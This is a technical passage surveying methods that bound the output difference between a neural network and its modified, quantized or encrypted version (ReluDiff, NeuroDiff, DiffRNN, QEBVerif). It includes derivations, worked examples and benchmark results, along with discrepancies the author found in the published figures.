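Forty-five of the networks are the ACAS Xu advisers, each with 300 hidden neurons. Their input regions come from earlier work and are numbered by the safety property checked there. Three more networks classify handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. One has three hidden layers of 100 neurons (3x100), another has two of 512 (2x512), and the third has four of 1,024 (4x1024). Each of 100 test images has two regions. In one, every pixel can vary by 3 grey levels out of 255 in either direction. In the other, three randomly chosen pixels can take any value and the remaining 781 are fixed. The last network recognises human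 activities, such as walking or sitting, from 561 statistics of a smartphone's motion sensors (HAR). It has one hidden layer of 500 neurons, and its regions let every input vary by 0.1 on a scale from -1 to 1.

The table shows how many problems each tool proved.

| Benchmark | Problems | ReluDiff | ReluVal | DeepPoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 142 | 123 | 69 | 8 |
| MNIST 3x100, three pixels | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
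| MNIST 2x512, three pixels | 100 | 100 | 100 | 80 |
| MNIST 4x1024, three pixels | 100 | 100 | 97 | 100 |
| MNIST 3x100, whole image | 100 | 100 | 47 | 34 |
| MNIST 2x512, whole image | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| MNIST 4x1024, whole image | 100 | 22 | 0 | 0 |
| HAR | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 842 | 745 | 413 | 322 |

The ACAS Xu figures are the published totals. The published per-property results add up to one fewer for each tool, 122 for ReluDiff and 68 for ReluVal, which doesn't affect the comparison.

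HAR illustrates the recurrence most directly. The network has only one hidden layer, so errors have almost no depth to grow through, yet neither older tool proved any of the 100 problems. The slack from up to 500 unstable neurons in each copy was enough to make them fail. ReluDiff proved all 100 problems in 29 seconds total.

On ACAS Xu, ReluDiff needs far less splitting than ReluVal. For property 4, ReluDiff proved all 42 problems in 47 seconds, while ReluVal proved 34 and took more than six hours, including the time spent on the eight it didn't finish. ReluDiff checked 66 thousand sub-regions, and ReluVal more than 66 million. ReluDiff's finished sub-regions had been halved about 14 times on average, compared with about 29 for ReluVal. ReluVal has to keep splitting until the two networks' separate errors are smaller than ε, which requires nearly all the influential neurons to be stable.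 ReluDiff can stop while many neurons are still unstable, as long as the paired neurons have similar values.

The advantage was smaller on the regions of properties 1 and 2. ReluDiff proved 28 of the 45 problems there and ReluVal proved 7, but ReluVal's total time was only 1.7 times ReluDiff's, partly because each unfinished problem counts as 30 minutes for either tool.

After a single forward pass on the largest digit classifier (4x1024), with no splitting, ReluDiff's bounds were nearly 100 times tighter than ReluVal's and about 10 times tighter than DeepPoly's. DeepPoly handles unstable neurons more precisely than ReluDiff does, so ReluDiff's lead must come from tracking the difference between the two networks. Paulsen and colleagues expected that using sloped lines to bound unstable neurons would tighten ReluDiff's bounds further.

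### Limits of the experiments

ReluDiff left 97 problems open, and 78 of them are among the 100 whole-image problems on the 4x1024 network. More time would probably not have helped much, because the proofs it did find there seem to have been quick. Those 100 problems took 141,605 seconds in total, so if each of the 78 open ones used its full 30 minutes, the 22 proofs took about 55 seconds each on average. With three free pixels, a few cuts can make a region much smaller, and ReluDiff proved all 100 of those problems on the same network in under five minutes. When 784 pixels vary at once, halving the range of one barely changes the region.

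None of the three tools found a counterexample in any of the 842 problems. ReluDiff also tests concrete inputs as it runs, so the open problems are probably true statements that its bounds were too loose to prove.

Paulsen and colleagues ran all the tools themselves and chose the values of ε. ReluVal and DeepPoly were built to analyse one network, and might have worked better with another way of merging the pair. The paper also does not state whether the program they timed used the printed upper bound in its ReLU rule or the tighter one. If it used the printed one, the method can do better than the experiments show.

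The experiments' most important limitation is the choice of modified networks. Pruning and retraining motivated the work, but the experiments include neither. Every comparison involves weight changes of about 0.1% or less, for which the advantage over separate bounding should be greatest according to the recurrence. Paulsen and Wang later evaluated NeuroDiff on the same 49 networks with the same truncation, so NeuroDiff's main benchmarks do not test larger changes either.

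## NeuroDiff: sloped bounds and extra symbols (2020)

The difference d that enters a pair of neurons is often an expression in the inputs, such as 0.1x1 - 0.1x2. If either neuron is unstable, ReluDiff replaces this expression with two numerical bounds, so terms in x1 and x2 can no longer cancel in later layers. Paulsen and Wang presented NeuroDiff in September 2020 to fix this. It keeps ReluDiff's formula for the weights, d = W'z + (W' - W)a, and still uses gradients to decide where to cut the input region. At the ReLU step, it uses sloped bounds instead of numerical ones and gives some unstable pairs a new symbol that stands for their difference in later layers.

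NeuroDiff returns "verified" if it finds a proof and "undetermined" if it runs out of time. Unlike ReluDiff, it doesn't test concrete inputs for counterexamples.

### Planes over a folded surface

The output difference of a pair is z = ReLU(n + d) - ReLU(n), where n is the input to the original neuron and n + d is the input to the modified one. The graph of z over n and d is a folded surface with four flat faces, one for each linear piece that ReluDiff's rules rely on. Its height is 0 where both neurons are off, d where both are on, n + d where only the modified neuron is on, and -n where only the original neuron is on.

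The surface folds along the line n = 0, where its height is max(0, d), and along the line n + d = 0, where its height is min(0, d). For any given d, the surface stays between these two heights, because z lies between 0 and d.

NeuroDiff tilts ReluDiff's horizontal planes along the d axis, so the bounds on z increase with d. Since d is bounded by linear functions of the inputs, z is too.

Let q be the upper expression for d, which ranges from q_min to q_max over the input region. Let p be the lower expression, which ranges from p_min to p_max. Paulsen and Wang use these bounds:

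| Bound on z | Expression | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Upper | q | q_min ≥ 0 |
| Upper | 0 | q_max ≤ 0 |
| Upper | (q - q_min) · q_max/(q_max - q_min) | otherwise |
| Lower | p | p_max ≤ 0 |
| Lower | 0 | p_min ≥ 0 |
| Lower | (p_max - p) · p_min/(p_max - p_min) | otherwise |

The proof for the upper bound is short. We know that z ≤ max(0, d), and d ≤ q, so z ≤ max(0, q). Any expression that is at least 0 and at least q on the whole region is therefore a sound upper bound. If q is never negative, q itself qualifies. If q is never positive, 0 does. In the remaining case q_min is negative and q_max is positive. The expression in the table is then at least 0, because q ≥ q_min and the other factors are positive. Subtracting q from it leaves

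(-q_min)(q_max - q)/(q_max - q_min),

which is also at least 0. The lower bound follows in the same way from z ≥ min(0, d).

The third upper expression is the sloped line that Neurify draws above a single ReLU, with q in place of the neuron's input. The line is furthest from the ReLU at the kink, and the gap there shrinks with the input range, from 3.8 for inputs between -7.6 and 7.6 to 0.2 for inputs between -0.4 and 0.4. Two similar networks have small differences even where the neurons themselves take large values, so a line drawn over the difference gives a much tighter bound.

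These planes are sound whatever the states of the two neurons, and they do not depend on n. If n can be 0, no plane that depends only on d can be lower than the third upper expression, because the surface reaches max(0, d) at n = 0.

### When one neuron is always on

The identities from ReluDiff allow tighter planes if one neuron of the pair is always on. If the neuron in f' is always on, then z = min(n', d), so z is at most d and its upper bound is q, whatever the sign of q. If the neuron in f is always on, then z = max(-n, d), so z is at least d and its lower bound is p. When both neurons are always on, the two rules together give z = d, as in ReluDiff.

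The opposite bounds can improve as well. Suppose the neuron in f is always on and never receives less than L. Then -n is at most -L, so an upper bound on z only has to stay above -L and above q. It no longer has to stay above 0. If -L lies between q_min and q_max, the bound is

-L + (q - q_min)(q_max + L)/(q_max - q_min).

This line starts at -L where q is smallest and meets q where q is largest. If the neuron in f' is always on and never receives less than L', and L' lies between p_min and p_max, the lower bound is

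L' - (p_max - p)(L' - p_min)/(p_max - p_min).

The slope in this last formula comes from the paper's supporting lemma. The paper prints a different slope, which uses a symbol it does not define for this case.

In the example for ReluDiff's rule, n was in [1, 3] and d in [-2, -0.5], and ReluDiff bounded z by [-2, -0.5]. NeuroDiff's lower bound is d and its upper bound is -1 + (d + 2)/3. The two bounds meet at d = -0.5, where z is exactly -0.5, and at d = -2 they place z between -2 and -1. The general upper plane would have been 0 for every d in the interval.

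### The toy network with sloped bounds

Paulsen and Wang illustrate the method on a network f with two inputs, both in [-2, 2], and two hidden layers of two neurons. The first layer computes 1.9x1 - 1.9x2 and 1.1x1 + x2. The second layer takes the outputs of these neurons, a1 and a2, and computes 2.1a1 - a2 and 0.9a1 + 1.1a2. The network's output is the first of these (after its ReLU) minus the second. Rounding every weight to the nearest whole number gives f'.

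The first pair of neurons differs by d = 0.1x1 - 0.1x2, which ranges from -0.4 to 0.4. Both neurons are unstable, so the third row applies for each bound, and its slope is 0.4/0.8 = 1/2. The output difference z1 lies between

0.05x1 - 0.05x2 - 0.2 and 0.05x1 - 0.05x2 + 0.2.

In one place the paper misprints the upper bound's coefficients as 0.5 instead of 0.05, though it gives the correct values later. The misprinted bound is unsound because at x1 = -2 and x2 = 2 it equals -1.8, while both neurons are off and the true difference is 0.

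This step alone doesn't improve on ReluDiff's interval for the pair, because the two expressions still have a largest value of 0.4 and a smallest value of -0.4. But NeuroDiff's bounds keep half of d as an expression. For the second pair, where d = -0.1x1, the same step shows that the output difference z2 lies between -0.05x1 - 0.1 and -0.05x1 + 0.1.

In the second layer, the weight formula gives

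- d = 2z1 - z2 - 0.1a1 for the first pair;
- d = z1 + z2 + 0.1a1 - 0.1a2 for the second pair.

NeuroDiff bounds a1 and a2 with Neurify's sloped lines. After the x1 and x2 terms partly cancel, the first pair's d lies between 0.055x1 - 0.005x2 - 0.88 and 0.055x1 - 0.005x2 + 0.5. The upper expression is always at least 0.38 and the lower one at most -0.76, so the first row of the table applies to both, and they pass through the ReLUs unchanged. The same happens to the second pair, whose d lies between 0.04x1 - 0.195x2 - 0.51 and 0.04x1 - 0.195x2 + 0.68. The second layer's ReLUs therefore add no slack, even though all four of its neurons are unstable.

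Subtracting the second pair's bounds from the first pair's puts the output difference between 0.015x1 + 0.19x2 - 1.56 and 0.015x1 + 0.19x2 + 1.01. Concretization then gives [-1.97, 1.42].

With Neurify's bounds on the activations but numerical bounds on z1 and z2, the same calculation gives [-3.11, 2.56], the interval that Paulsen and Wang report for ReluDiff. This result requires the tighter upper bound, min(Q, U'), for two unstable neurons. The rule that Paulsen and colleagues printed in the earlier paper would give an upper bound of 8 on z1.

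### A symbol for an unstable pair

The remaining slack in z1 is 0.2 on either side of its central expression, and it reaches the output along two paths. The first pair in the second layer multiplies z1 by 2, and the second pair multiplies it by 1. The output subtracts the second pair from the first, so the true effect of z1 is 2z1 - z1 = z1. The interval calculation instead takes z1 at its largest on one path and at its smallest on the other, so 0.2 of slack becomes 0.6.

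NeuroDiff's second technique introduces a new symbol, x3, to stand for z1. It sets both bounds on z1 to x3 and records that x3 lies between 0.05x1 - 0.05x2 - 0.2 and 0.05x1 - 0.05x2 + 0.2. In later layers, NeuroDiff treats x3 the same way as x1 and x2, so its terms can cancel. It substitutes the recorded bounds only at the end, when it computes numerical bounds.

If the second layer's ReLUs left every expression unchanged, the output would contain 2x3 - x3 = x3, and the bound would shrink by 0.4 on each side, to [-1.57, 1.02]. But the symbol also changes the expressions entering those ReLUs. The upper expression for the first pair is now 2x3 - 0.045x1 + 0.095x2 + 0.1, which can be as low as -0.42. Without the symbol, the expression included 0.4 of slack (twice 0.2), which kept it positive. The third row of the table now applies, with a slope of about 0.6, and the other three expressions also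 need tilting. This adds back 0.08 of slack at the lower end and 0.16 at the upper end, so the final interval is [-1.65, 1.18].

The table compares the results on this network. The last row is the exact range for these weights. The lower end occurs at x1 = 20/11 and x2 = -2, and the upper end at x1 = x2 = 2.

| Method | Bound on the output difference | Width |
|---|---|---|
| Neurify on each network, then subtraction | [-21.83, 21.12] | 42.95 |
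| ReluDiff with Neurify's activation bounds | [-3.11, 2.56] | 5.67 |
| NeuroDiff, sloped planes only | [-1.97, 1.42] | 3.39 |
| NeuroDiff, sloped planes and x3 | [-1.65, 1.18] | 2.83 |
| True range | [-1.07, 0.62] | 1.69 |

### Which neurons get a symbol

Adding a symbol for every unstable pair would take a lot of computation and could make the bounds worse. If NeuroDiff also introduced x4 for the first pair in the second layer, the bounds on x4 would contain x3, whose bounds contain x1 and x2. Every time the tool needed a number for an expression containing x4, it would have to substitute twice, and in a deep network it could have to substitute through many layers. Input splitting repeats this work for every box.

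NeuroDiff therefore removes such back-references when it creates a symbol. It replaces x3 with its bounds inside the bounds on x4, so x4 depends only on the inputs. The drawback is that a symbol in a later layer can undo the benefit of one in an earlier layer. Here, x3 was introduced so that its terms could cancel at the output, but the x3 terms that passed through x4's pair are now hidden inside x4 and can no longer cancel against those arriving from the second pair.

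NeuroDiff spends most of its time multiplying weight matrices by matrices of symbolic bounds, and each new symbol slows this down by adding a coefficient to every bound. For an ACAS Xu network, a bound has five input coefficients and a constant, so 50 extra symbols would make it about nine times as long. A bound for a digit classifier already has 784 input coefficients, so 50 more would hardly change its length.

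Paulsen and Wang settled on a heuristic. Errors from the earliest layers pass through the most later layers and have the most room to grow, so unstable pairs there get symbols first. The total number of symbols is proportional to

N = N_1 + N_2/2 + N_3/3 + ... + N_L/L,

where N_k is the number of unstable neurons in layer k. If four layers had 100, 200, 300 and 400 unstable neurons, N would be 400. That is enough for everything in the first two layers and a third of the third layer, with nothing left for the fourth. The discount 1/k is a choice based on experience, and no theorem supports it.

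### Results on the aircraft networks

The experiments reuse ReluDiff's networks, 16-bit truncation and 30-minute limit, with up to 12 threads. Paulsen and Wang added Neurify's activation bounds to ReluDiff and called the result ReluDiff+, so that the comparison would not attribute Neurify's improvement to NeuroDiff. Any remaining gap between NeuroDiff and ReluDiff+ comes from how they handle the difference between the two networks.

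The ACAS Xu problems came in two versions, one with ReluDiff's tolerance of ε = 0.05 and one with a tighter tolerance of ε = 0.01. The table shows totals of the published results for the individual properties.

| ε | NeuroDiff proved | NeuroDiff total time | ReluDiff+ proved | ReluDiff+ total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 143 of 143 | 35 minutes | 141 of 143 | 2.1 hours |
| 0.01 | 138 of 143 | 4.6 hours | 91 of 143 | 26.8 hours |

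Paulsen and Wang state that NeuroDiff completed 53 more tasks than ReluDiff+ at ε = 0.01, out of 142, but their per-property figures add up to 47 more, out of 143. In those figures, making the tolerance five times stricter reduced the number of proofs by five for NeuroDiff and by fifty for ReluDiff+.

The speedup depends strongly on the property. For property 4 at ε = 0.01, NeuroDiff proved all 42 problems in 3.8 seconds, while ReluDiff+ took 9,115 seconds and left five unsolved. For property 1, whose region is much harder, NeuroDiff was only about five times faster and left four of 45 problems unsolved. The largest speedups, above 5,000 times, come from single problems that NeuroDiff solved in a fraction of a second and on which ReluDiff+ timed out. Since a timeout counts as 1,800 seconds, these figures are lower bounds on the true speedups.

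### Larger input regions

With the digit classifiers, Paulsen and Wang kept ε at 1 and enlarged the input region instead. They ran this test only on the 4x1024 network, because both tools handled the smaller ones easily. NeuroDiff was sometimes slower than ReluDiff+, but only by seconds, on the small digit classifiers and the activity network, where computing with extra symbols took more time than it saved.

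The pixel test now lets between 15 and 27 randomly chosen pixels vary, up from three in ReluDiff's experiments. Each row of the table covers 100 problems.

| Free pixels | NeuroDiff proved | NeuroDiff time (s) | ReluDiff+ proved | ReluDiff+ time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 100 | 237 | 100 | 1,610 |
| 18 | 100 | 541 | 88 | 34,506 |
| 21 | 100 | 1,004 | 30 | 145,065 |
| 24 | 99 | 7,860 | 1 | 179,716 |
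| 27 | 83 | 49,824 | 0 | 180,000 |

Both tools slow down or fail abruptly as more pixels are left free. ReluDiff+ went from 88 proofs to one when six more pixels were free, and NeuroDiff's running time grew about fiftyfold between 21 and 27 pixels. Input splitting probably explains much of this abruptness. When one forward pass is nearly enough, a few splits finish the proof, but when the first bound is several times too wide, the tool has to split along many pixels, and each additional one can double the number of boxes. A moderately tighter bound therefore lets the tool handle several more free pixels before this happens, rather than saving a fixed share of the time.

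In the whole-image test, Paulsen and Wang raised the perturbation p from ReluDiff's 3 grey levels to as many as 8. NeuroDiff handled perturbations up to 6, while ReluDiff+ began to have trouble at 4. Paulsen and Wang point out that the input region at 6 has about 10^138 times the volume of the region at 4. The ratio is this large because the region has 784 dimensions, although each pixel's range is only 1.5 times as wide.

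### What each technique contributes

To measure the effect of each idea, Paulsen and Wang ran the whole-image test with only the sloped planes, with only the symbols, and with both. They recorded the smallest ε that a single forward pass could prove, averaged over the test images. A smaller average means a tighter bound.

| Perturbation p | ReluDiff+ | Planes only | Symbols only | Both (NeuroDiff) |
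|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 1.02 | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.36 |
| 5 | 1.60 | 1.06 | 1.47 | 0.56 |
| 6 | 2.29 | 1.47 | 2.19 | 0.79 |
| 7 | 3.02 | 1.92 | 2.96 | 1.04 |
| 8 | 3.80 | 2.39 | 3.77 | 1.30 |

As the region grows, the bounds of both complete tools loosen by about the same factor. From p = 3 to p = 8, the perturbation grows by a factor of 2.7, and the provable ε grows by a factor of about 6.5 for NeuroDiff and 6.4 for ReluDiff+, so ε grows roughly with the square of the perturbation. A wider region widens the range of each difference, which increases the slack at each unstable pair. It also makes more neurons unstable, so more pairs contribute slack. The weight changes are the same in every row, so the size of the region alone can make a proof fail.

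NeuroDiff does not slow this growth. Its bounds stay between 2.8 and 3 times tighter than ReluDiff+'s, well below the factor of five in the paper's abstract, though single problems may have reached that. In practice, NeuroDiff can verify a larger region for the same tolerance, since its average ε at p = 7 is about the same as ReluDiff+'s at p = 4. Teuber and colleagues later found with VeryDiff that tracking differences also helps verify larger input regions.

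At p = 3, the symbols alone help as much as the planes alone. At p = 8, the symbols alone improve the average by less than 1%, yet adding them to the planes cuts it from 2.39 to 1.30. Paulsen and Wang concluded from the results that symbols work well when much of the network is stable. The toy network shows why, because its x3 has to pass through a second layer in which every neuron is unstable. ReluDiff's rule would replace the expression containing x3 with two numbers at that layer, leaving nothing to cancel at the output, so x3 would not improve ReluDiff's interval at all. The sloped planes let a scaled copy of x3 through. With a small perturbation, most pairs are stable and symbols pass through unchanged even without sloped planes.

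The ReluDiff program itself may have improved between the two papers. In its own paper, ReluDiff proved only 22 of the 100 whole-image problems on this network at p = 3 and ε = 1. In the ablation, ReluDiff+ reaches an average ε of 0.59 on that test in one pass, which should be enough for most of them. On ACAS Xu at ε = 0.05, ReluDiff's total was 123, against 141 for ReluDiff+. Paulsen and Wang describe ReluDiff+ as only slightly better than the original, so Neurify's bounds are unlikely to account for the whole improvement. A plausible cause of the rest is the tighter upper bound for two unstable neurons, which corrects one entry in ReluDiff's table of nine cases, since the interval reported for ReluDiff on the toy network already depends on it.

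## Recurrent and quantized networks (2020 to 2023)

ReluDiff and NeuroDiff rely on the ReLU having only two straight pieces. Many networks use smooth activation functions instead, and recurrent networks, which read their input as a sequence, also feed their own earlier outputs back in. *DIFFRNN* (Mohammadinejad, Paulsen and colleagues, July 2020) extended difference tracking to smooth activations and recurrent networks two months before NeuroDiff appeared. It keeps ReluDiff's pairing of neurons and its formula for the weights but needs new rules for the activations.

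### Pairing neurons across time steps

A vanilla recurrent network has one layer of neurons and applies it again at every time step. At step t it computes

n(t) = W h(t-1) + V x(t) + b and h(t) = σ(n(t)).

Here x(t) is the part of the input that arrives at step t, h(t-1) is the layer's output from the previous step, and σ is either tanh or the sigmoid, σ(u) = e^u/(1 + e^u). Both functions always increase and flatten out at the ends. After the last step, another set of weights turns h into the network's output.

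Unrolling the loop gives a feed-forward network with one layer per time step and the same weights in every layer. DiffRNN pairs each neuron at step t in f with the same neuron at step t in f'. With z(t) for the difference h'(t) - h(t), the difference entering the neurons is

d(t) = W'z(t-1) + (W' - W)h(t-1) + (V' - V)x(t).

The first two terms are ReluDiff's formula. The third is its first-layer formula, which here applies at every step because each step takes a new input. A sequence of 14 steps therefore loosens the bounds as much as 14 layers would, and the same weight change enters at each step.

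### Twelve cases for the sigmoid

After applying the weights, DiffRNN must bound z = σ(n + d) - σ(n), where n lies in [L, U] and d in [P, Q]. Since σ is increasing, z increases with d for any n. The minimum of z is therefore at d = P and the maximum at d = Q, which leaves n as the only variable.

For a fixed positive d, the graph of z over n is a single hump. It peaks at n = -d/2, where n and n + d are symmetric around the steepest point of the curve, and falls towards zero on both sides. For a negative d the hump is upside down. The extreme value over [L, U] is therefore at L, -d/2 or U, depending on whether -d/2 lies left of the interval, inside it or right of it. Three positions, two signs of d and two bounds make 12 cases, and each needs only a few evaluations of σ. The same cases work for tanh, because tanh(u) = 2σ(2u) - 1.

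Suppose n lies in [-2, 2] and d in [-0.1, 0.2]. The hump's height for the sigmoid is tanh(d/4), so z lies in [-0.025, 0.050]. Subtracting the two output ranges would give [-0.77, 0.78], which is about 20 times as wide. The sigmoid shrinks every difference at least fourfold because its slope never exceeds 1/4, whereas tanh can leave a difference almost unchanged because its slope reaches 1.

In DiffRNN, only the bounds on each network's own values are linear, although Mohammadinejad and colleagues describe its bounds as linear. DiffRNN takes these linear bounds from POPQORN, a verifier for single recurrent networks. Its bounds on z are constants, so at every neuron it discards the dependence of the difference on the input. ReluDiff keeps the expression for d where both neurons are always on, but a curved activation has no always-on case. For ReLU networks, NeuroDiff's sloped planes avoid losing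 the dependence on the input.

### Products inside an LSTM

A long short-term memory network (LSTM) is a recurrent network that also carries a cell state c(t) from step to step. It computes

c(t) = F(t)c(t-1) + I(t)G(t) and h(t) = O(t) tanh(c(t)),

multiplying entry by entry. The gates F, I and O are sigmoids of weighted sums of h(t-1) and x(t), so they lie between 0 and 1 and control how much passes through. G is a tanh of another such sum. The weighted sums need nothing new, but the products do. Their differences take two forms:

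- σ(n + d)(m + e) - σ(n)m, for F(t)c(t-1);
- σ(n + d) tanh(m + e) - σ(n) tanh(m), for the other two products.

In the first, m is the old cell state in f, and e is its difference between the two networks. Adding and subtracting σ(n + d)m, the trick behind ReluDiff's weight formula, turns the expression into

(σ(n + d) - σ(n))m + σ(n + d)e.

The first form grows with e because a sigmoid is always positive, and the second because tanh is increasing, so the extremes of both occur at the ends of e's interval. Three variables remain, and Mohammadinejad and colleagues found no short list of cases for them. DiffRNN instead uses differential evolution to search for the largest and smallest values during the analysis. This general-purpose optimiser repeatedly improves a set of candidate points.

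An optimiser can miss the true maximum, which would make the bound unsound. DiffRNN therefore uses dReal, a solver for nonlinear constraints, to check whether any point in the box exceeds the bound. dReal either proves that no such point exists or reports one that exceeds the bound to within a small numerical tolerance. If it reports a point, DiffRNN moves the bound outwards by 0.01 and repeats the check. Because of the tolerance, dReal may report a point that does not actually exceed the bound, but this can only loosen the bound.

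The change in c(t) depends on eight variables, too many to optimise at once. DiffRNN bounds the two products separately and adds the results, which ignores any connection between the products. Including the product for h(t), each cell needs six optimisations per time step, plus the dReal checks.

### What DiffRNN proved

In a small example with two neurons and two time steps, where the weights of f' are rounded to whole numbers, POPQORN on the merged network bounds the difference within [-1.91, 1.93], and DiffRNN bounds it within [-0.34, 0.54]. On two identical recurrent networks, POPQORN could not prove any ε below 2, while DiffRNN proved every ε above zero.

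For the main experiments, Mohammadinejad and colleagues rounded the weights from 32-bit to 16-bit floating point, so the weight changes are about as small as in ReluDiff's tests. They again used the digit images (MNIST) and the activity data (HAR), splitting each image into a sequence of 4, 7 or 14 parts and each set of motion statistics into a sequence of 3 or 11. The input regions either let every input vary by 1% of its range in each direction or let three randomly chosen inputs take any value. The baselines were CROWN, which bounds a single network with linear expressions, for feed-forward networks and POPQORN for recurrent networks. Each row of the table covers 600 problems.

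| Networks | Data | ε | Proved by DiffRNN | Proved by the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward, sigmoid | MNIST | 1 | 600 | 224 |
| Feed-forward, tanh | HAR | 2 | 591 | 282 |
| Vanilla recurrent, tanh | MNIST | 1 | 502 | 141 |
| Vanilla recurrent, tanh | HAR | 2 | 598 | 478 |
| LSTM | HAR | 0.1 | 600 | 0 |

The published results for each network sum to 2,891 proofs for DiffRNN and 1,125 for the baselines, while the paper's text gives 2,887 and 1,140. The published LSTM times also contain an error. The paper labels them as averages per problem, but they range from 11,820 to 35,519 seconds across the two tools despite a 30-minute limit, so they may be totals for 100 problems.

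DiffRNN proved fewer problems on longer sequences. With every pixel varying, it proved all 100 for the digit network with 4 steps, 57 for the one with 7 and 50 for the one with 14. The networks with more steps had fewer neurons, so width doesn't explain the decline.

On LSTMs for the digit images, neither tool proved any of the problems. Mohammadinejad and colleagues report that the difference intervals become loose after two time steps, so dReal has larger boxes to search and performs poorly. DiffRNN makes one pass and then returns "proved" or "unknown". It has no counterpart to ReluDiff's input splitting, so it cannot tighten a loose first bound. Mohammadinejad and colleagues estimate that it gives tight bounds only for recurrent networks with one layer and at most 20 steps.

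### Rounding the activations as well

All the modified networks so far differ from the originals only in their weights. A chip that computes with small integers also rounds the activation of every hidden neuron, which adds an error that ReluDiff and NeuroDiff do not model. *QEBVerif* (Zhang, Song and Sun, 2022) demonstrates this error on a network with two hidden neurons. Quantizing only the weights changes the output by at most 0.044 on the input region, but quantizing the activations too raises the maximum to 0.067.

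QEBVerif models fixed-point numbers, which are integers read as multiples of 2^-F. To store a value v, the quantized network rounds 2^F · v to the nearest integer and then clamps it, which means replacing any result outside the range that Q bits can hold with the nearest end of that range. With 4 bits, F = 2 and no negative numbers, the available values are 0, 0.25, 0.5 and so on up to 3.75. A hidden neuron rounds its weighted sum the same way and clamps it to [0, t], where t is the largest available value. The clamp at 0 has the same effect as the ReLU, but the original network has no clamp at t.

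Rounding moves a number by at most half the spacing between available values, so the difference entering a pair of neurons becomes

d = W'z + (W' - W)a + (b' - b) + r, with |r| ≤ 2^-(F+1).

Only the last term is new. In the experiments F is Q - 2, so r can reach 1/8 with 4 bits, 1/128 with 8 bits and 1/512 with 10. This term remains even if quantization leaves every weight unchanged, and later layers amplify it like any other difference. The difference also no longer starts at zero, because the original network divides an 8-bit pixel value by 255 and the fixed-point format divides it by 256, so the inputs differ by up to 1/256.

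### Eighteen cases for a clamp and a ReLU

The activation step must bound z = clamp(n') - ReLU(n). The original neuron has the same three states as in ReluDiff, but the quantized neuron has six. Its input range can lie entirely below 0, between 0 and t, or above t, or it can cross 0, t or both. This gives 18 combinations, compared with nine in ReluDiff.

Zhang and colleagues treat them much as ReluDiff does, by using d to eliminate one of the two neurons. Suppose the original neuron is always on and the quantized neuron's input is never negative but may exceed t. Then

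z = min(n', t) - n = min(d, t - n),

which lies between min(P, t - U) and min(Q, t - L). If the quantized neuron's input never exceeds t, the upper clamp has no effect and ReluDiff's nine cases return. For two unstable neurons, the published algorithm uses the tighter upper bound min(Q, U'), which ReluDiff's authors had left in a footnote. At the end, it intersects each result with the interval from plain subtraction, so the rules can never do worse than subtraction.

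The interval version of QEBVerif's analysis applies these steps with numbers only. The symbolic version extends DeepPoly's linear bounds to rounding and clamping, bounds both networks by expressions in the inputs, and subtracts those expressions at each neuron to get d. According to the paper, d then comes from the shared inputs, as in a merged network, instead of from the previous layer's z.

### Handing the rest to an exact solver

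If the analysis cannot prove the bound, QEBVerif writes the problem as a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. The constraints describe f, f' and the input region, and require the outputs to differ by at least ε. QEBVerif encodes the absolute value of this difference with the identity |u| = 2max(u, 0) - u. The solver Gurobi then looks for an input that satisfies all the constraints. Any such input is a counterexample, and if none exists, the networks agree within ε. With enough time the method settles every problem, which ReluDiff's interval bounds cannot guarantee.

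The layer-by-layer analysis also speeds up this step by identifying neurons that cannot switch between cases, which need fewer whole-number variables. QEBVerif can also add the difference interval of each hidden pair as an extra constraint. The encoding of the two networks already implies these constraints, but adding them reduces the solver's search space.

Zhang and colleagues tested networks with 310 to 4,890 neurons, counting inputs and outputs. They used 4, 6, 8 and 10 bits for weights and activations, and 8 bits for inputs. For the digit classifiers, each pixel varied by 3 grey levels, and the five values of ε ran from 1 to 8. The table shows how many of 150 problems each analysis proved without the exact solver.

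| Hidden layers | Separate bounding, 8 bits | Interval version, 8 bits | Symbolic version, 8 bits | Symbolic version, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1x100 | 64 | 135 | 136 | 88 |
| 2x100 | 0 | 66 | 108 | 49 |
| 3x100 | 0 | 0 | 86 | 1 |
| 2x512 | 1 | 50 | 128 | 35 |
| 4x1024 | 0 | 0 | 27 | 1 |

On the one-layer network at 8 bits, the interval version gives a narrower output bound than the symbolic version, 0.89 wide on average against 1.02, because its errors have little depth to grow through. It loses this advantage quickly as depth increases, and only the symbolic version gives useful results on the deeper networks. The tolerances are generous, since an ε of 8 is 40% of the usual range of the scores, and ReluDiff used an ε of 1.

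With very few bits, the symbolic version can prove fewer problems than separate bounding. On the smallest input regions for an ACAS Xu network, it proved 24 of 25 problems at 8 bits. At 4 bits it proved none, while separate bounding proved 15. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the large rounding term, which enters every expression and grows from layer to layer.

The exact solver made up for much of this. On one ACAS Xu network and the four smaller digit classifiers, with a limit of one hour per problem, the symbolic analysis alone proved 60.19% of the problems. Adding the MILP step settled 85.67%, and adding the difference intervals as constraints settled another 79 problems, for a total of 88.59%. The extra constraints slowed Gurobi down on some problems, possibly because of its search heuristics. Zhang and colleagues left the 4x1024 network, which has 4,890 neurons, out of this experiment,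 so the exact method has no published result at that size.

### Polynomials in place of activations

*Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* (Kern, Manino and colleagues, 2026) compares a network f with a version f' that runs on encrypted data and has the same weights but different activation functions. The encryption scheme, CKKS, allows only additions, multiplications and rotations of arrays, so f' must replace each activation function with a polynomial. The polynomial is accurate only within a chosen interval, so the method first proves that no input can push a neuron outside it. It then bounds f' - f by extending VeryDiff, the zonotope tool from Teuber and colleagues.

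Since W' = W, the weight formula reduces to d = Wz, and every difference originates in an activation. For a polynomial p that stands in for σ,

p(n') - σ(n) = (p(n') - σ(n')) + (σ(n') - σ(n)).

The first bracket is at most the polynomial's approximation error. The second equals d times a slope of σ somewhere between n and n', so it lies between d times the smallest slope and d times the largest. If d can take either sign, a straight line above this wedge-shaped region and another below it give bounds that are linear in d. Kern and colleagues take these lines from an earlier tool, RaVeN. Setting the smallest slope to 0 and the largest to 1, as for a ReLU, gives exactly NeuroDiff's two sloped planes. The same construction works for any activation whose slope is bounded, and its bounds depend on d, unlike DiffRNN's constants. Kern and colleagues then make the two lines parallel so that they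 fit VeryDiff's zonotopes.

The method also handles convolutional layers. A convolution is a weighted sum that reuses the same weights at many positions, so the weight formula applies unchanged.

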